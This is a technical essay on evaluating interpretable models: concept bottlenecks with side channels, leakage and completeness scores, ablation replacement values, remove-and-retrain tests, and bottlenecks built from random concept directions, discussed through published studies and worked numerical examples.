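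The linear residual model on CelebA is the clearest example of an improvement with little loss of accuracy. The most accurate version was right 84.75% of the time when trained with the penalty and 84.94% without it. Debot and Marra then looked at how each version predicted "young". Without the penalty, many of the ten largest weights belonged to unnamed side-channel neurons. With it, the large weights belonged to concepts such as "gray hair", and the side channel's share of the total weight fell sharply. Weight size is only a rough guide to how much the model uses a neuron, because a neuron whose value varies widely can have a large effect through a small weight.

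### When the concepts suffice but the task predictor doesn't

The other three models did much worse on MNIST-Addition. They were either very accurate but completely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate. The digits contained all the information needed for the task, so missing information can't explain this.

Debot and Marra illustrate the problem with exclusive or (XOR). Suppose a linear task predictor has to output "yes" when exactly one of two concepts, black wings and a yellow belly, is present. It starts with a constant b, adds a weight w₁ if the wings are black and a weight w₂ if the belly is yellow, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero.

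| Black wings | Yellow belly | Correct answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | b ≤ 0 |
| yes | no | yes | w₁ + b > 0 |
| no | yes | yes | w₂ + b > 0 |
| yes | yes | no | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two "yes" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the two "no" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no choice of weights gets more than three of the four cases right. A side channel solves the problem with two neurons, one for "black wings without a yellow belly" and one for "a yellow belly without black wings". The task predictor only has to add them. Both neurons depend entirely on the two concepts, so the side channel contributes a calculation but no new information about the bird.

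The same pattern occurs in MNIST-Addition, where each possible sum is a separate yes-or-no output. The output for "7" should be "yes" for the pairs (0, 7) and (7, 0), and "no" for (0, 0) and (7, 7). A linear layer can't satisfy all four conditions, for the same reason as before. A linear layer could add the digits if the model instead chose the sum with the highest score. For digits a and b, giving each candidate sum s the score 2s(a + b) − s² puts the highest score at s = a + b. So the linear model's dependence on the side channel comes partly from having a separate yes-or-no output for each sum.

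A long enough list of rules can express addition, so the concept memory reasoner should have been accurate even with the side channel closed. Its accuracy was low because of the way it learned the rules. When Debot and Marra gave it rules from a decision tree and let it learn three more, it came close to perfect on both accuracy and independence.

A low score can therefore mean that concepts are missing, that the task predictor is too simple, or that the model learned to use the side channel when it didn't need to. The remedies are, respectively, to add concepts, to use a more flexible task predictor, or to add the penalty. People like linear task predictors because they can read them, but a linear predictor may need to rely more on the side channel, which they can't read.

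### The completeness score

An older measure asks how much of the relevant information the concepts contain. In 2022, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, defined the completeness score as

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x).

I stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The numerator is how much the concepts reduce uncertainty about the answer, and the denominator is how much the concepts and the input together reduce it. A score of 1 means that the input adds no information about the answer once the concepts are known.

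To estimate C, Havasi and colleagues also run the model with and without its side channel, but they close it differently. They train a small network to guess z from the concepts, and feed that guess to the task predictor. The estimate is

C ≈ (H(y) + average log-probability of the right answer with z guessed from c) / (H(y) + average log-probability of the right answer with z computed from x),

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing anything.

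In the XOR example, the two concepts determine the answer, so C is 1. The small network can work out both side-channel neurons from the concepts, so the guessed z is as good as the real one. If the task predictor uses only those two neurons, replacing them with a constant makes it give the same answer every time. When the four combinations of concept values are equally common, the runs with the real neurons and with the constant agree on half of the cases, so Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score is only 50%.

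The scores can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose a hospital model predicts whether patients will get worse, and one concept, low blood pressure, splits them into two equal groups with risks of 80% and 20%. The side channel splits each group in half again, giving risks of 95% and 65% in the first group and 35% and 5% in the second. With a threshold of 50%, the side channel never changes the prediction, so the Sidechannel Independence Score is 100%. The concept provides about 0.28 of the 0.39 bits available, so the completeness score is about 71%.

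Debot and Marra object that completeness can be perfect even when nobody can follow the prediction. In one of their cases, the side channel produces a logic rule for each input. For an input with all five concepts present, the rule is "yes if all five are present", and the answer is correct. But the side channel could also have produced "yes if the first two are present", or just "yes". Under the last rule, the answer doesn't depend on the concepts, yet completeness would still be high because the concepts contain enough information to predict which rule the side channel produces.

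Havasi and colleagues could reply that the independence score doesn't show whether a side channel is needed. A score of 50% might mean that the designers left out important concepts or, as with XOR, that they left out none. The score also doesn't measure changes in confidence, and a doctor deciding which patient to see first would care whether the confidence was 65% or 95%. Havasi and colleagues propose using completeness both to diagnose a missing concept and to understand how much a model relies on its side channel. Debot and Marra's cases undermine only the second use.

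The experiments by Havasi and colleagues support that first use. They trained models with only some of the concepts, on hospital records and on the bird photographs, then added the rest group by group. The hospital task was to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, using concepts such as "severe fever". As the concept set grew, completeness rose towards 1. With the side channel closed, the model was as accurate as one trained without a side channel, which suggests that the side channel carried only what the concepts lacked.

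On the bird data, completeness reached 1 while additional concepts still improved predictions made from the true concept values. Havasi and colleagues attribute this to features that the photograph doesn't show, such as the colour of a hidden belly. Knowing the colour would help identify the species, but a side channel that receives only the photograph can't supply it. Completeness therefore measures the concepts against the information in the input, and a score of 1 doesn't mean the concept set is enough for perfect accuracy.

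### Dropping the side channel at random during training

CREAM limits its side channel by randomly switching it off completely during training, with probability p, so the task predictor has to learn to work without it. At test time, users can switch the channel off to get an answer based only on concepts, which the model has been trained to give.

Kalampalikis and colleagues divide the credit for the model's predictions between the concepts and the side channel using Shapley values, a method from game theory. With only two routes, this requires just the four runs described earlier. A route's credit is the improvement from opening it, averaged over the case where the other route is closed and the case where it is already open. They call the concepts' share of the total credit "concept channel importance".

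They measure improvement by the fall in the model's loss, but the calculation can be illustrated with accuracy. In the invented example with 1,000 images, opening the bottleneck adds 380 correct answers when the side channel is closed and 10 when it is open, so the bottleneck's credit is the average, 195. Opening the side channel adds 390 correct answers when the bottleneck is closed and 20 when it is open, for a credit of 205. Concept channel importance is the bottleneck's share of the total credit, 195 / 400, or about 0.49. This is just below the minimum of 0.5 that Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend, even though the model gets 880 images right with the bottleneck alone.

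They also shuffled each route's values among the test images and recorded how much accuracy fell.

| Task | Concept channel importance | Points lost, concepts shuffled | Points lost, side channel shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes, eight concepts | 0.80 | 59 | 35 |
| Clothes, eleven concepts | 0.94 | 72 | 3 |
| Birds | 0.96 | 72 | 1 |
| Smiling faces | 0.92 | 30 | 1 |

In the first row, the concepts' importance is 0.80, well above the recommended minimum of 0.5, but shuffling the side channel lowers accuracy by 35 points, so at least 35% of the answers must have changed. The model meets the minimum because the concepts contribute more than the side channel on average, but for about a third of the images the answer can't be explained from the concepts.

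Dropout allows this because of what it optimises. The average training loss is

p × (loss of the bottleneck-only run) + (1 − p) × (loss of the full run).

Both terms reward accuracy, and neither penalises a difference between the runs. A high p trains the model more often on the concepts alone, but the full run can still use the side channel wherever that improves its answers. With the eight clothing concepts, CREAM kept the accuracy of an ordinary network even when p was close to 1. That is far above the 60% that the concepts allow, so much of the accuracy still came from the side channel.

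Dropout does make a difference when the model can learn to use either route. Kalampalikis and colleagues removed groups of concepts from the bird dataset and retrained. CREAM kept nearly the same accuracy with 55% of the concepts removed. With dropout at p = 0.1, importance fell below 0.5 once about 40% of the concepts were removed, but at p = 0.8 it stayed above 0.5 even with about 90% removed.

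Debot and Marra compared a version of this dropout with their penalty, using the concept residual model on CelebA. Dropout raised the Sidechannel Independence Score only as far as it could without hurting accuracy, and the penalty raised it further. The comparison favours the penalty because the penalty targets almost exactly what the score measures. But the result also fits the formula above, since dropout gives a model no reason to sacrifice accuracy in the full run. Dropout suits users who want a good concept-only answer as a fallback, while those who want the concepts to explain the model's normal answers need the penalty or must remove the side channel.

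### Steerling-8B: concepts and a residual in a language model

The company Guide Labs has built a side channel into a language model with eight billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, which generates text by filling in blanked-out tokens, a block at a time. Just before the output, a concept module splits the last hidden state h, the final list of activations for a token, into three parts:

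h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for known concepts, which have labels from the start. An automated pipeline produced more than 33,000 of these concepts and labelled the training text with them. The second part, u, is a similar sum over a much larger set of discovered concepts that the model learns during training. The residual ε is the remainder, h − k − u. The output layer is linear, so each token's logit is also a sum of three parts, and people can trace the first two to individual concepts.

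The discovered concepts make it less clear where the bottleneck ends, because people can inspect each one's value but nobody decided beforehand what it should mean. Several removal runs are possible, and each measures something different.

| Parts left in place | What the run tests |
|---|---|
| known, discovered | whether the concept module is enough without the residual |
| known | whether the labelled concepts are enough |
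| discovered, residual | whether the model needs the labelled concepts |

Running the model with all three parts does not test the concepts, because the parts add up to the original hidden state whatever values the concepts take. The same is true of a sparse autoencoder's output plus its reconstruction error.

An earlier design from the same company offers evidence about the first run. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes models in which only the known and discovered concepts reach the output layer, with no residual. The researchers trained three sizes of two kinds of language model, each with and without the concept module. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was almost the same in each pair, so a language model can work well without a residual if it is trained that way from the start.

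Ismail and colleagues give no results with the discovered concepts removed, and the model could be relying mostly on these. In both designs, part of the training pushes u to match everything in the hidden state that the correct known concepts leave out. If the labelled concepts captured very little, the discovered ones would learn to supply nearly all of it, and the residual would still be small. A small residual is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on the labelled concepts.

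For Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues measure concept contribution, which compares the sizes of the three parts of a logit:

(|known| + |discovered|) / (|known| + |discovered| + |residual|).

They report that models route more of their predictions through the concept module as training compute grows. But their measure, concept contribution, is the concepts' share of the total absolute size of all contributions to a logit, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing the concepts. Suppose the known concepts add 4 to a logit, the discovered concepts subtract 4, and the residual adds 1. Concept contribution is 8/9, or 89%, although removing all the concepts would leave the logit unchanged. Or suppose the concepts add 9 to the logits of both "judge" and "jury", and the residual adds 1 to "judge" alone. Concept contribution for "judge" is 90%, but only the residual makes its logit higher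 than that of "jury". The measure also combines known and discovered concepts, so a high value could come entirely from concepts that had no label.

Madsen and colleagues separate two requirements that largely match reliance and meaning. Causal faithfulness requires a concept's stated contribution to predict what happens when someone changes the concept. Semantic faithfulness requires the concept's description to be accurate, and the concepts together to account for enough of the output. In their example of a failure, a "sports" concept also carries information about gender, so its label is incomplete even if its effect on the output is exactly as stated.

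A sceptic could object that training towards labelled concepts may make them look causal when they aren't. For example, the labels train the module to detect legal text whether or not the rest of the model depends on a "legal" concept to choose the next word. The transformer could compute its predictions in some other form, with the concept module attached at the end as a good detector. Every logit would still split exactly into concept contributions and a residual, even if random numbers replaced the known part, because the residual would change to offset them.

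Changing a concept by hand also gives no evidence that the model used that concept to reach its original answer. If someone raises the value of "legal" at the output layer and holds everything else fixed, the logits change by exactly the predicted amount. Madsen and colleagues count this agreement as a strength of the design, and it is useful for steering the model. But the output layer is linear, so adding any direction to the last hidden state would have an equally predictable effect.

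The paper's training recipe partly addresses this problem by applying dropout to the residual. The residual then can't always cancel errors in the concepts, so bad concept values lead to bad predictions, and training pushes the output layer to depend on the concept module. Dropout does less to make it depend on the labelled concepts in particular, because the discovered ones remain available.

A removal test with a control would address the objection more directly. An experimenter could switch off the residual and the discovered concepts, count how many predicted tokens stay the same, and repeat the run with random directions of equal size in place of the labelled concepts. Ranjbar and colleagues used a control of this kind when they compared zeroing the most influential concept values with zeroing random ones. If the labelled concepts preserved far more of Steerling-8B's predictions than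 the random directions did, that would show they carry information the output layer uses. Removing only the labelled concepts, again with a random control, would then show whether the predictions depend on them when everything else is available.

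## What stands in for a removed path, and when both paths suffice

The bird classifier's task predictor requires a number from every attribute unit and every side-channel neuron, so an experimenter who closes either path still has to supply numbers in its place. Poorly chosen numbers can lower the score by themselves. In the bottleneck-only run, that drop makes the bottleneck look less sufficient than it is, and in the bypass-only run, it makes the bottleneck look more necessary than it is.

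### Four replacement values

Suppose the side channel carries a single number, which is 5 for every crow and 3 for every cuckoo. The task predictor treats numbers above 4 as evidence for "crow" and numbers below 4 as evidence for "cuckoo", in proportion to their distance from 4.

Zero is the simplest replacement, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a network. Here, a real cuckoo's number is 1 below the neutral point and zero is 4 below, so zeros push every photograph towards "cuckoo" four times as strongly as a real cuckoo would. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes a search for a small part of a language model that can do a task alone. Replacing everything else with zeros required a larger part than replacing it with averages.

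If crows and cuckoos are equally common, the average is 4, which is exactly neutral. In a real network, an average may be neutral overall but not for a particular input. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied language models that judged statements true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed in one detail, and compared each replacement value with the midpoint of the pair's two activations. If those activations are 6.1 and 5.9, and the average over all statements is 4, the replacement is 2 away from the midpoint, 20 times as far as either activation. An average can also be a value that never occurs. If a neuron is −1 for birds on land and +1 for birds on water, its average may be 0, and later layers could respond to 0 in any way.

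Resampling replaces the removed path's value with one from another input. The network really produces such a value, but it describes the other input. A photograph of a crow may receive the value 3 from a photograph of a cuckoo, and a wrong answer could then come from the conflict between the two paths. Results from a single donor input are also noisy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed layers from a language model with seven billion parameters, using values from 15 other prompts as replacements. On average the replacements cancelled the removed layer's contribution, but the effect varied a lot between donors.

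The fourth option is to learn a constant. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, search for the constant that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to its normal ones. They distinguish deletion, which removes the information the path carried about the input, from spoofing, which inserts false information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of values that never arose in training. Any replacement that ignores the input deletes all of the path's information about it, so any difference in damage between two such replacements must come from spoofing. Random replacements can't do less damage on average than the best constant, because each value they draw would do at least as much damage if used as a constant.

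Li and Janson tried this on GPT-2 small, an early language model that can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". They removed its components one at a time. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did 33.0% as much damage as using the average, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as using zero. By their argument, most of the damage from the three common replacements was spoofing.

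The learned constant can also mislead, because it makes a removal look as harmless as possible. If 85% of the photographs show crows, the best constant may be close to 5, which tilts the model towards "crow" by default. The closed channel then still reflects how common crows are, so the baseline run should have the same default. Debot and Marra's learned replacement for the side channel is similar, except that it is trained together with the model.

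### Lost information or unfamiliar values

A drop in accuracy may mean that the network needed the removed information, or only that it received values it had never seen in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled dataset, with the average colour. A network trained on intact photographs classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly, but only 0.5% of the altered ones. A network of the same design trained on altered photographs classified 63.53% of them correctly. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore held most of the necessary information, and the first network failed mainly because it had never learned to use such images.

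Hooker and colleagues tested feature-importance methods, which rank pixels by how much they matter to a classifier. The usual test removed the top-ranked pixels and measured the drop in accuracy. Their alternative, remove and retrain (ROAR), removes those pixels from both the training and the test images and trains a new network from scratch. Removing the pixels that a good method ranks highest should lower the new network's accuracy more than removing random pixels does, but many popular methods failed this test.

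One objection, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledged, is that the new network isn't the one under test. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that for a single trained model the cause of a drop is unambiguous: the prediction changed because the features were replaced. A model for which the altered input was in-distribution would be a different model.

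One of Hooker and colleagues' own demonstrations supports this objection, I think more than they intended.

Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and removed the other twelve first. The frozen model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until the informative features were removed. They counted this in favour of retraining. But the features shared a source of noise, and a linear model can use the twelve to estimate that noise and subtract it from the four. The frozen model therefore depended on the twelve features, and retraining showed only that another model could be as accurate without them.

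A new model can also learn from information that the old one ignored. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) argue that this is part of the reason explanation methods score poorly under ROAR. Removing the pixels that most support an answer leaves those that count against it, and a new network can learn the answer from these. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes another leak, in which the network predicts the label from the shape of the removed region. For example, it could identify a bird from a bird-shaped grey patch.

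The second leak doesn't affect a test that closes a whole route with one constant, since the constant is the same for every input, but leftover information does. If someone closes the bottleneck and retrains, the side channel can learn to supply whatever information the attributes supplied before. Retraining therefore shows whether the side channel could supply that information, while freezing the weights shows whether it already does.

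*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) counts retraining among the more defensible tests because it controls for unfamiliar inputs. But *Unifying VXAI* (2025) objects that retraining doesn't directly assess the original explanation for a specific input.

Freezing also has a weakness, which Hase and colleagues illustrate with a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the experimenter replaces it with a mask symbol that never appeared in training. The model's output for that symbol depends largely on arbitrary factors, such as the model's random starting weights, so these factors also partly determine the word's measured importance.

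Their solution is to include removals in the original training, so that the model learns to answer from each text both intact and with most of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. The test then uses the kind of input the model was trained on, and the tested model is still the one people use. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, vary the share of removed words from none to all, and add a statistical test of whether the altered inputs produce activations like those from training. CREAM's dropout has a similar benefit, because its task predictor was also trained with the side channel closed.

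For a finished model, two methods stay closer to the original than full retraining does, but neither tests exactly that model. Cai and colleagues freeze the hidden layers and retrain only the final classification layer. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes a copy of the model on random removals that don't depend on the explanation under test, so the copy can't learn the label from the pattern of removal.

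A control that takes less work is to remove random parts and measure the damage. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) includes this control for circuits, which are small parts of a network that account for a particular behaviour. The circuits consisted of sparse autoencoder features in an image classifier, and median values replaced the removed features. Removing the identified circuit scored 99.6% for necessity, where 100% means that the classifier did no better than with every feature replaced. Removing random features scored 78.1%, so a high necessity score alone would have been weak evidence for the circuit. Keeping only the identified circuit scored 94.1%, compared with 30.2% for keeping only random features, so this test separated the two much better.

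### When either route is enough

Even with ideal replacement values, no single number measures how much the bottleneck matters in the invented example from earlier. Opening the bottleneck adds 38 points of accuracy when the side channel is closed, but only 1 point when the side channel is open. The two paths carry much the same information, so opening either one adds little when the other is already open.

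The Shapley credits calculated earlier come to 19.5 points for the bottleneck and 20.5 for the side channel. They add up to the full run's entire 40-point lead over the baseline, and they don't depend on which route opens first. That makes the split useful when someone needs one number per route. But no run in the experiment changes accuracy by 19.5 points, and the split doesn't mean that the bottleneck produced about half of the correct answers. Three very different models can have exactly the same split:

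| Model | Full | Bottleneck-only | Bypass-only | Baseline | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either route is enough | 90 | 88 | 89 | 50 | −37 |
| Each route adds its own part | 90 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 50 | 0 |
| The routes work only together | 90 | 50 | 51 | 50 | +39 |

The interaction is the full score minus the bottleneck-only and bypass-only scores, plus the baseline. It is negative when the routes duplicate each other and positive when the model needs both. The Shapley value for each route is its own gain over the baseline plus half the interaction, so the bottleneck gets 38 − 37/2 = 19.5 points in the first model and 0 + 39/2 = 19.5 in the third. Reporting only the Shapley values therefore hides the fact that the first model could do without its bottleneck and the third couldn't.

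A negative interaction does not show which route the full run uses. An experimenter can investigate this by giving the two routes conflicting information, such as a crow's attribute values and a cuckoo's side channel, and checking which one the answer follows. Resampling is a poor way to delete information because it creates this kind of conflict, but here the conflict is useful. The combination is still unlike anything from training.

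### Later layers that make up for a removed part

Redundancy can also lie in the layers after the removed part. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report an example in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using GPT-2 small and sentences like the one about Mary and John. Three of the model's attention heads, units that move information between positions in the text, help write the correct name to the output. The correct name normally leads the other by 2.57 logits. Removing all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28, about 11%, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times the sum of the damage from the individual removals.

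To check that later heads were compensating, Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads and held the backups their method had identified at their normal outputs, so the backups couldn't adjust. The lead then fell sharply. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout, so compensation doesn't require training with parts missing.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that many of these backup components already oppose the signal in the intact model, although researchers often describe the effect as self-repair, as if the backups switched on in response to damage. Suppose one part adds 10 to a logit and a later part subtracts 60% of that contribution, for a net effect of 4. Removing the first part also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by 4 instead of 10, even though no other part has taken over its work. In their true-or-false task, 68 of 81 later components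 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those 68 opposed it.

If they are right, the small drop correctly measures how much the answer depends on the removed part once all later effects are included. It understates only the part's direct contribution.

Compensation also varies with model size. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) compares models from one family after removing heads with a combined direct contribution of 0.5 logits. The rest of the network fully compensated for the loss in the 410-million-parameter model, but about 0.38 logits of the loss remained in the 12-billion-parameter model. A part that seems dispensable in a small model may therefore matter in a larger one.

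All this requires later layers that can respond to the removal. There are many such layers after a sparse autoencoder in the middle of a language model, but none when a concept bottleneck is followed only by a single linear layer.

### Scores that prefer the worse candidate

Replacement values can even affect which of two candidate explanations scores better. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) examined this for circuits in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. To score a circuit, researchers keep its connections and replace the signals on all the others, much as in a bottleneck-only run. The faithfulness score was the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the intact model's on 100 prompts, so lower was better.

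Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of equal size, so neither benefited from keeping more of the model. They judged which circuit was better by how often its answers matched the intact model's on 100 other prompts. For one task, which asks for a later year, they counted valid answers instead. The tests on these other prompts always used resampled values. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the other prompts.

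They first made candidate circuits by swapping components in and out of known ones, so that no search method could be the cause of misranking. The score misranked some candidates in all 14 tasks. In the year task, it misranked 4.4% of candidate pairs when the replacement values were resampled and 53.4% when they were zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the higher-scoring circuit was on average 25.5 points worse.

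They then compared the circuits that four automated search methods found in pretrained language models for four tasks. The table gives the share of pairs that the score misranked.

| Search method | Resampled values | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The misrankings in the first column are less serious than they look. The preferred circuit in those pairs was only about one or two points worse on average, a difference that could easily change with another 100 prompts. KL divergence and agreement also measure different things, so they would sometimes rank circuits differently whatever the replacement. The increase from the first column to the others is better evidence that replacement values matter, because the circuits and their order on the second test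 stayed the same. But the second test itself used resampling, which probably favours the first column.

For a more direct test, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, the score then ranked the better circuit higher, both on the prompts they had used to choose the connections and on new ones. They tried up to 50 sets of connections per pair and needed only one to work. Restoring 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough in 60 pairs, but the largest sets restored 80%. The result shows that the surrounding signals can reverse a ranking, but not how often they are the main cause of a wrong one.

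Choosing between two bottlenecks by their bottleneck-only scores carries the same risk. Scoring both again with a different replacement value takes little compute and tests whether the ranking depends on that value.

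## High accuracy from meaningless concepts

A bottleneck can pass every comparison described so far, even with ideal replacement values, while its labels have nothing to do with its content. The bird classifier with the binary code was an invented example. Schmalwasser and colleagues built real ones out of random numbers and came close to the accuracy of networks without a bottleneck.

### Random directions in place of concepts

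In a post-hoc concept bottleneck, each concept is a direction in the frozen network's activations, given by a list of weights that normally come from examples of the concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues instead drew the weights from a normal distribution, scaled each direction to length one and kept it fixed. They trained only the task predictor, a single linear layer. Because the directions were random, giving any of these units a concept name such as "yellow belly" would be arbitrary.

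They varied the number of random directions on four image datasets: the bird photographs, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and Elements, a synthetic set of coloured and textured shapes. On all four, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck as the number of directions grew. Bottlenecks with real concepts were only slightly more accurate than bottlenecks with the same number of random directions.

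These random bottlenecks have no side channel, so closing one reduces the model to guessing, and the bottleneck-only run agrees with the full run on every image. With enough directions, an otherwise identical model without a bottleneck is hardly more accurate. These good scores correctly indicate that the model relies on the bottleneck, not that its concepts are meaningful. Similarly, the small gap between Yuksekgonul and colleagues' post-hoc model and the original network, within three points on birds, can't establish that the model's concepts matched their names. Trained concepts may still be far more meaningful than random ones, but accuracy doesn't measure that difference.

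### How the task predictor undoes the projection

Suppose a network has only two activations, a and b, and answers "crow" when a − b is above zero. Two random units compute 3a − b and a + 2b. For one photograph, their values are 5 and 4:

3a − b = 5

a + 2b = 4

Doubling the first equation and adding the second gives 7a = 14, so a = 2 and b = 1. The random units preserve all the information in a and b, because a = (2c₁ + c₂)/7 and b = (3c₂ − c₁)/7 for every photograph, where c₁ and c₂ are the units' values.

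The task predictor can compute the network's score, a − b, without working out a and b separately, because the score equals (3c₁ − 2c₂)/7, which is (15 − 8)/7 = 1 here. A linear task predictor with weights of 3/7 and −2/7 therefore gives exactly the original answers. If someone had named the units "yellow belly" and "black wings", these weights would seem to show that yellow bellies count for "crow" and black wings count against it.

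A bottleneck often needs fewer units than the network has activations, because activations are often redundant. If a third activation always equals a + b, there are still only two unknowns. Two equations are enough to solve for them, so two random units are enough.

Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the general result under three assumptions:

- The activations lie exactly in a flat subspace with m dimensions, which may be far fewer than the number of activations. Each list of activations can then be written as Uz, where U is a fixed matrix and z is a list of m numbers.
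- The original network computes its answer from these activations with a linear layer W followed by softmax, which turns scores into probabilities.
- The bottleneck computes c = σ(PUz), where P is a random matrix with at least m rows and σ is a function that can be inverted.

Inverting σ gives PUz. The matrix PU has at least as many rows as columns and, because P is random, its columns are independent with probability 1. Its pseudoinverse (PU)⁺ therefore recovers z exactly. Multiplying by U restores the activations, and W does the rest:

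h(c) = softmax(W U (PU)⁺ σ⁻¹(c)).

The experiments left out σ, so everything before the softmax reduces to one matrix, which a linear task predictor can learn. With a non-linear σ, the task predictor would also have to be non-linear.

There is evidence that real activations stay close to a curved surface with few dimensions, though they don't lie exactly in a flat subspace. For such curved surfaces, a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that random projections roughly preserve distances. The number of projections needed grows in proportion to the surface's dimension but only with the logarithm of the number of activations. A flexible enough task predictor can then approximately undo the projection. In the experiments, a linear decoder reconstructed the activations from their random projections with steadily smaller error as the number of random directions rose, which fits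 this account.

### Taking the concepts at face value

Meaningless units are useful only because the task predictor can learn to use them. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore replace the task predictor with a fixed rule that maps true concepts to classes. In Elements, each object has a shape, a colour and a texture, so the rule for "red striped square" requires those three concepts. If the unit called "red" responds to something else, the rule can't adapt. Koh and colleagues' independent training is similar, since its task predictor learns only from true concept values.

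The experiments compared concept predictors trained on different images or labels. Some were trained on images unlike those in the task. Others were trained on the task's own images, with labels from CLIP, DINOv3, and the object detector Grounding DINO, which all match images to text. With 36 classes, random guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

| What the concept predictor learned from | Concept values right | Classes right, trained task predictor | Classes right, fixed rule |
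|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% random label noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
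| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained task predictor hides every failure. Testing the concepts on images like the ones they were learned from can also hide failures. For example, the concepts learned from abstract patterns were 98% accurate on abstract patterns.

Random label errors do little harm because they largely average out. If a quarter of the labels for "red" are flipped at random, red objects have an average label of 0.75 and other objects 0.25, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates them. Systematic errors don't average out, so if a labelling model marks "boat" whenever it detects water, the concept predictor learns to detect water.

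The 4% for Grounding DINO is an extreme case. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute it to the difference between the natural images the detector learned from and plain shapes on white backgrounds. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) compares the same detector's labels with human annotations. On the bird photographs, the detector had an average precision of 97% and a recall of 90%. On Shapes3D, a set of synthetic 3D scenes, its average precision was 18% and its recall was 64%.

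Few real datasets have the true concept labels that this kind of check needs. For concepts learned from other images, Schmalwasser and colleagues offer a substitute that needs no concept labels for the task. They train a classifier to tell the concept images from the task images and compute 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's error rate. The result is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it never makes a mistake. In their experiments, this number had a correlation above 0.9 with how much worse the concept predictor did on the new images.

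Their measure for labelling models looks less useful. It is the average correlation between label errors and the network's activations, and a lower value should mean less systematic error. Grounding DINO had the lowest at 0.142, followed by CLIP at 0.152 and DINOv3 at 0.155. The three rank in the opposite order on fixed-rule accuracy.

### Wrong meaning or wrong scale

A low score under the fixed rule doesn't always mean the units fail to detect their concepts. Suppose the "red" unit outputs 0.3 for red objects and 0.1 for others, while the "blue" unit outputs 0.6 for blue objects and 0.4 for others. Each unit separates its own colour perfectly. But picking the colour with the highest value would give "blue" every time, and with a cut-off at 0.5, no object would ever be labelled red. A trained linear layer can correct both problems through its weights and constants.

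The results suggest that scale matters. When the training images contained several objects that all had the concept, only 70% of concept values were right, yet the fixed rule got 99% of classes right. That would be hard to explain if the rule used only yes-or-no readings that were 70% accurate. More likely, the units ranked the concepts correctly but their cut-offs were in the wrong place.

The pattern is reversed with Grounding DINO's labels, where 85% of concept values are right but only 4% of classes are. A unit that always outputs "absent" is right 75% of the time for a concept found in a quarter of the images, so the 85% may come largely from absent concepts. The units may have failed to detect the concepts that were present, or detected them with scores too low for the rule to use.

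Scale alone can't explain the result for the abstract patterns. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared each learned concept direction with the direction learned from true labels, using cosine similarity, which ignores scale. The similarity was 0.96 for concepts learned from task images but 0.47 for those learned from abstract patterns, so the directions themselves had changed. This comparison can't show whether scale alone explains the Grounding DINO result, because its similarity was 0.02, the same as for the model trained with random label noise, which got 98% of classes right.

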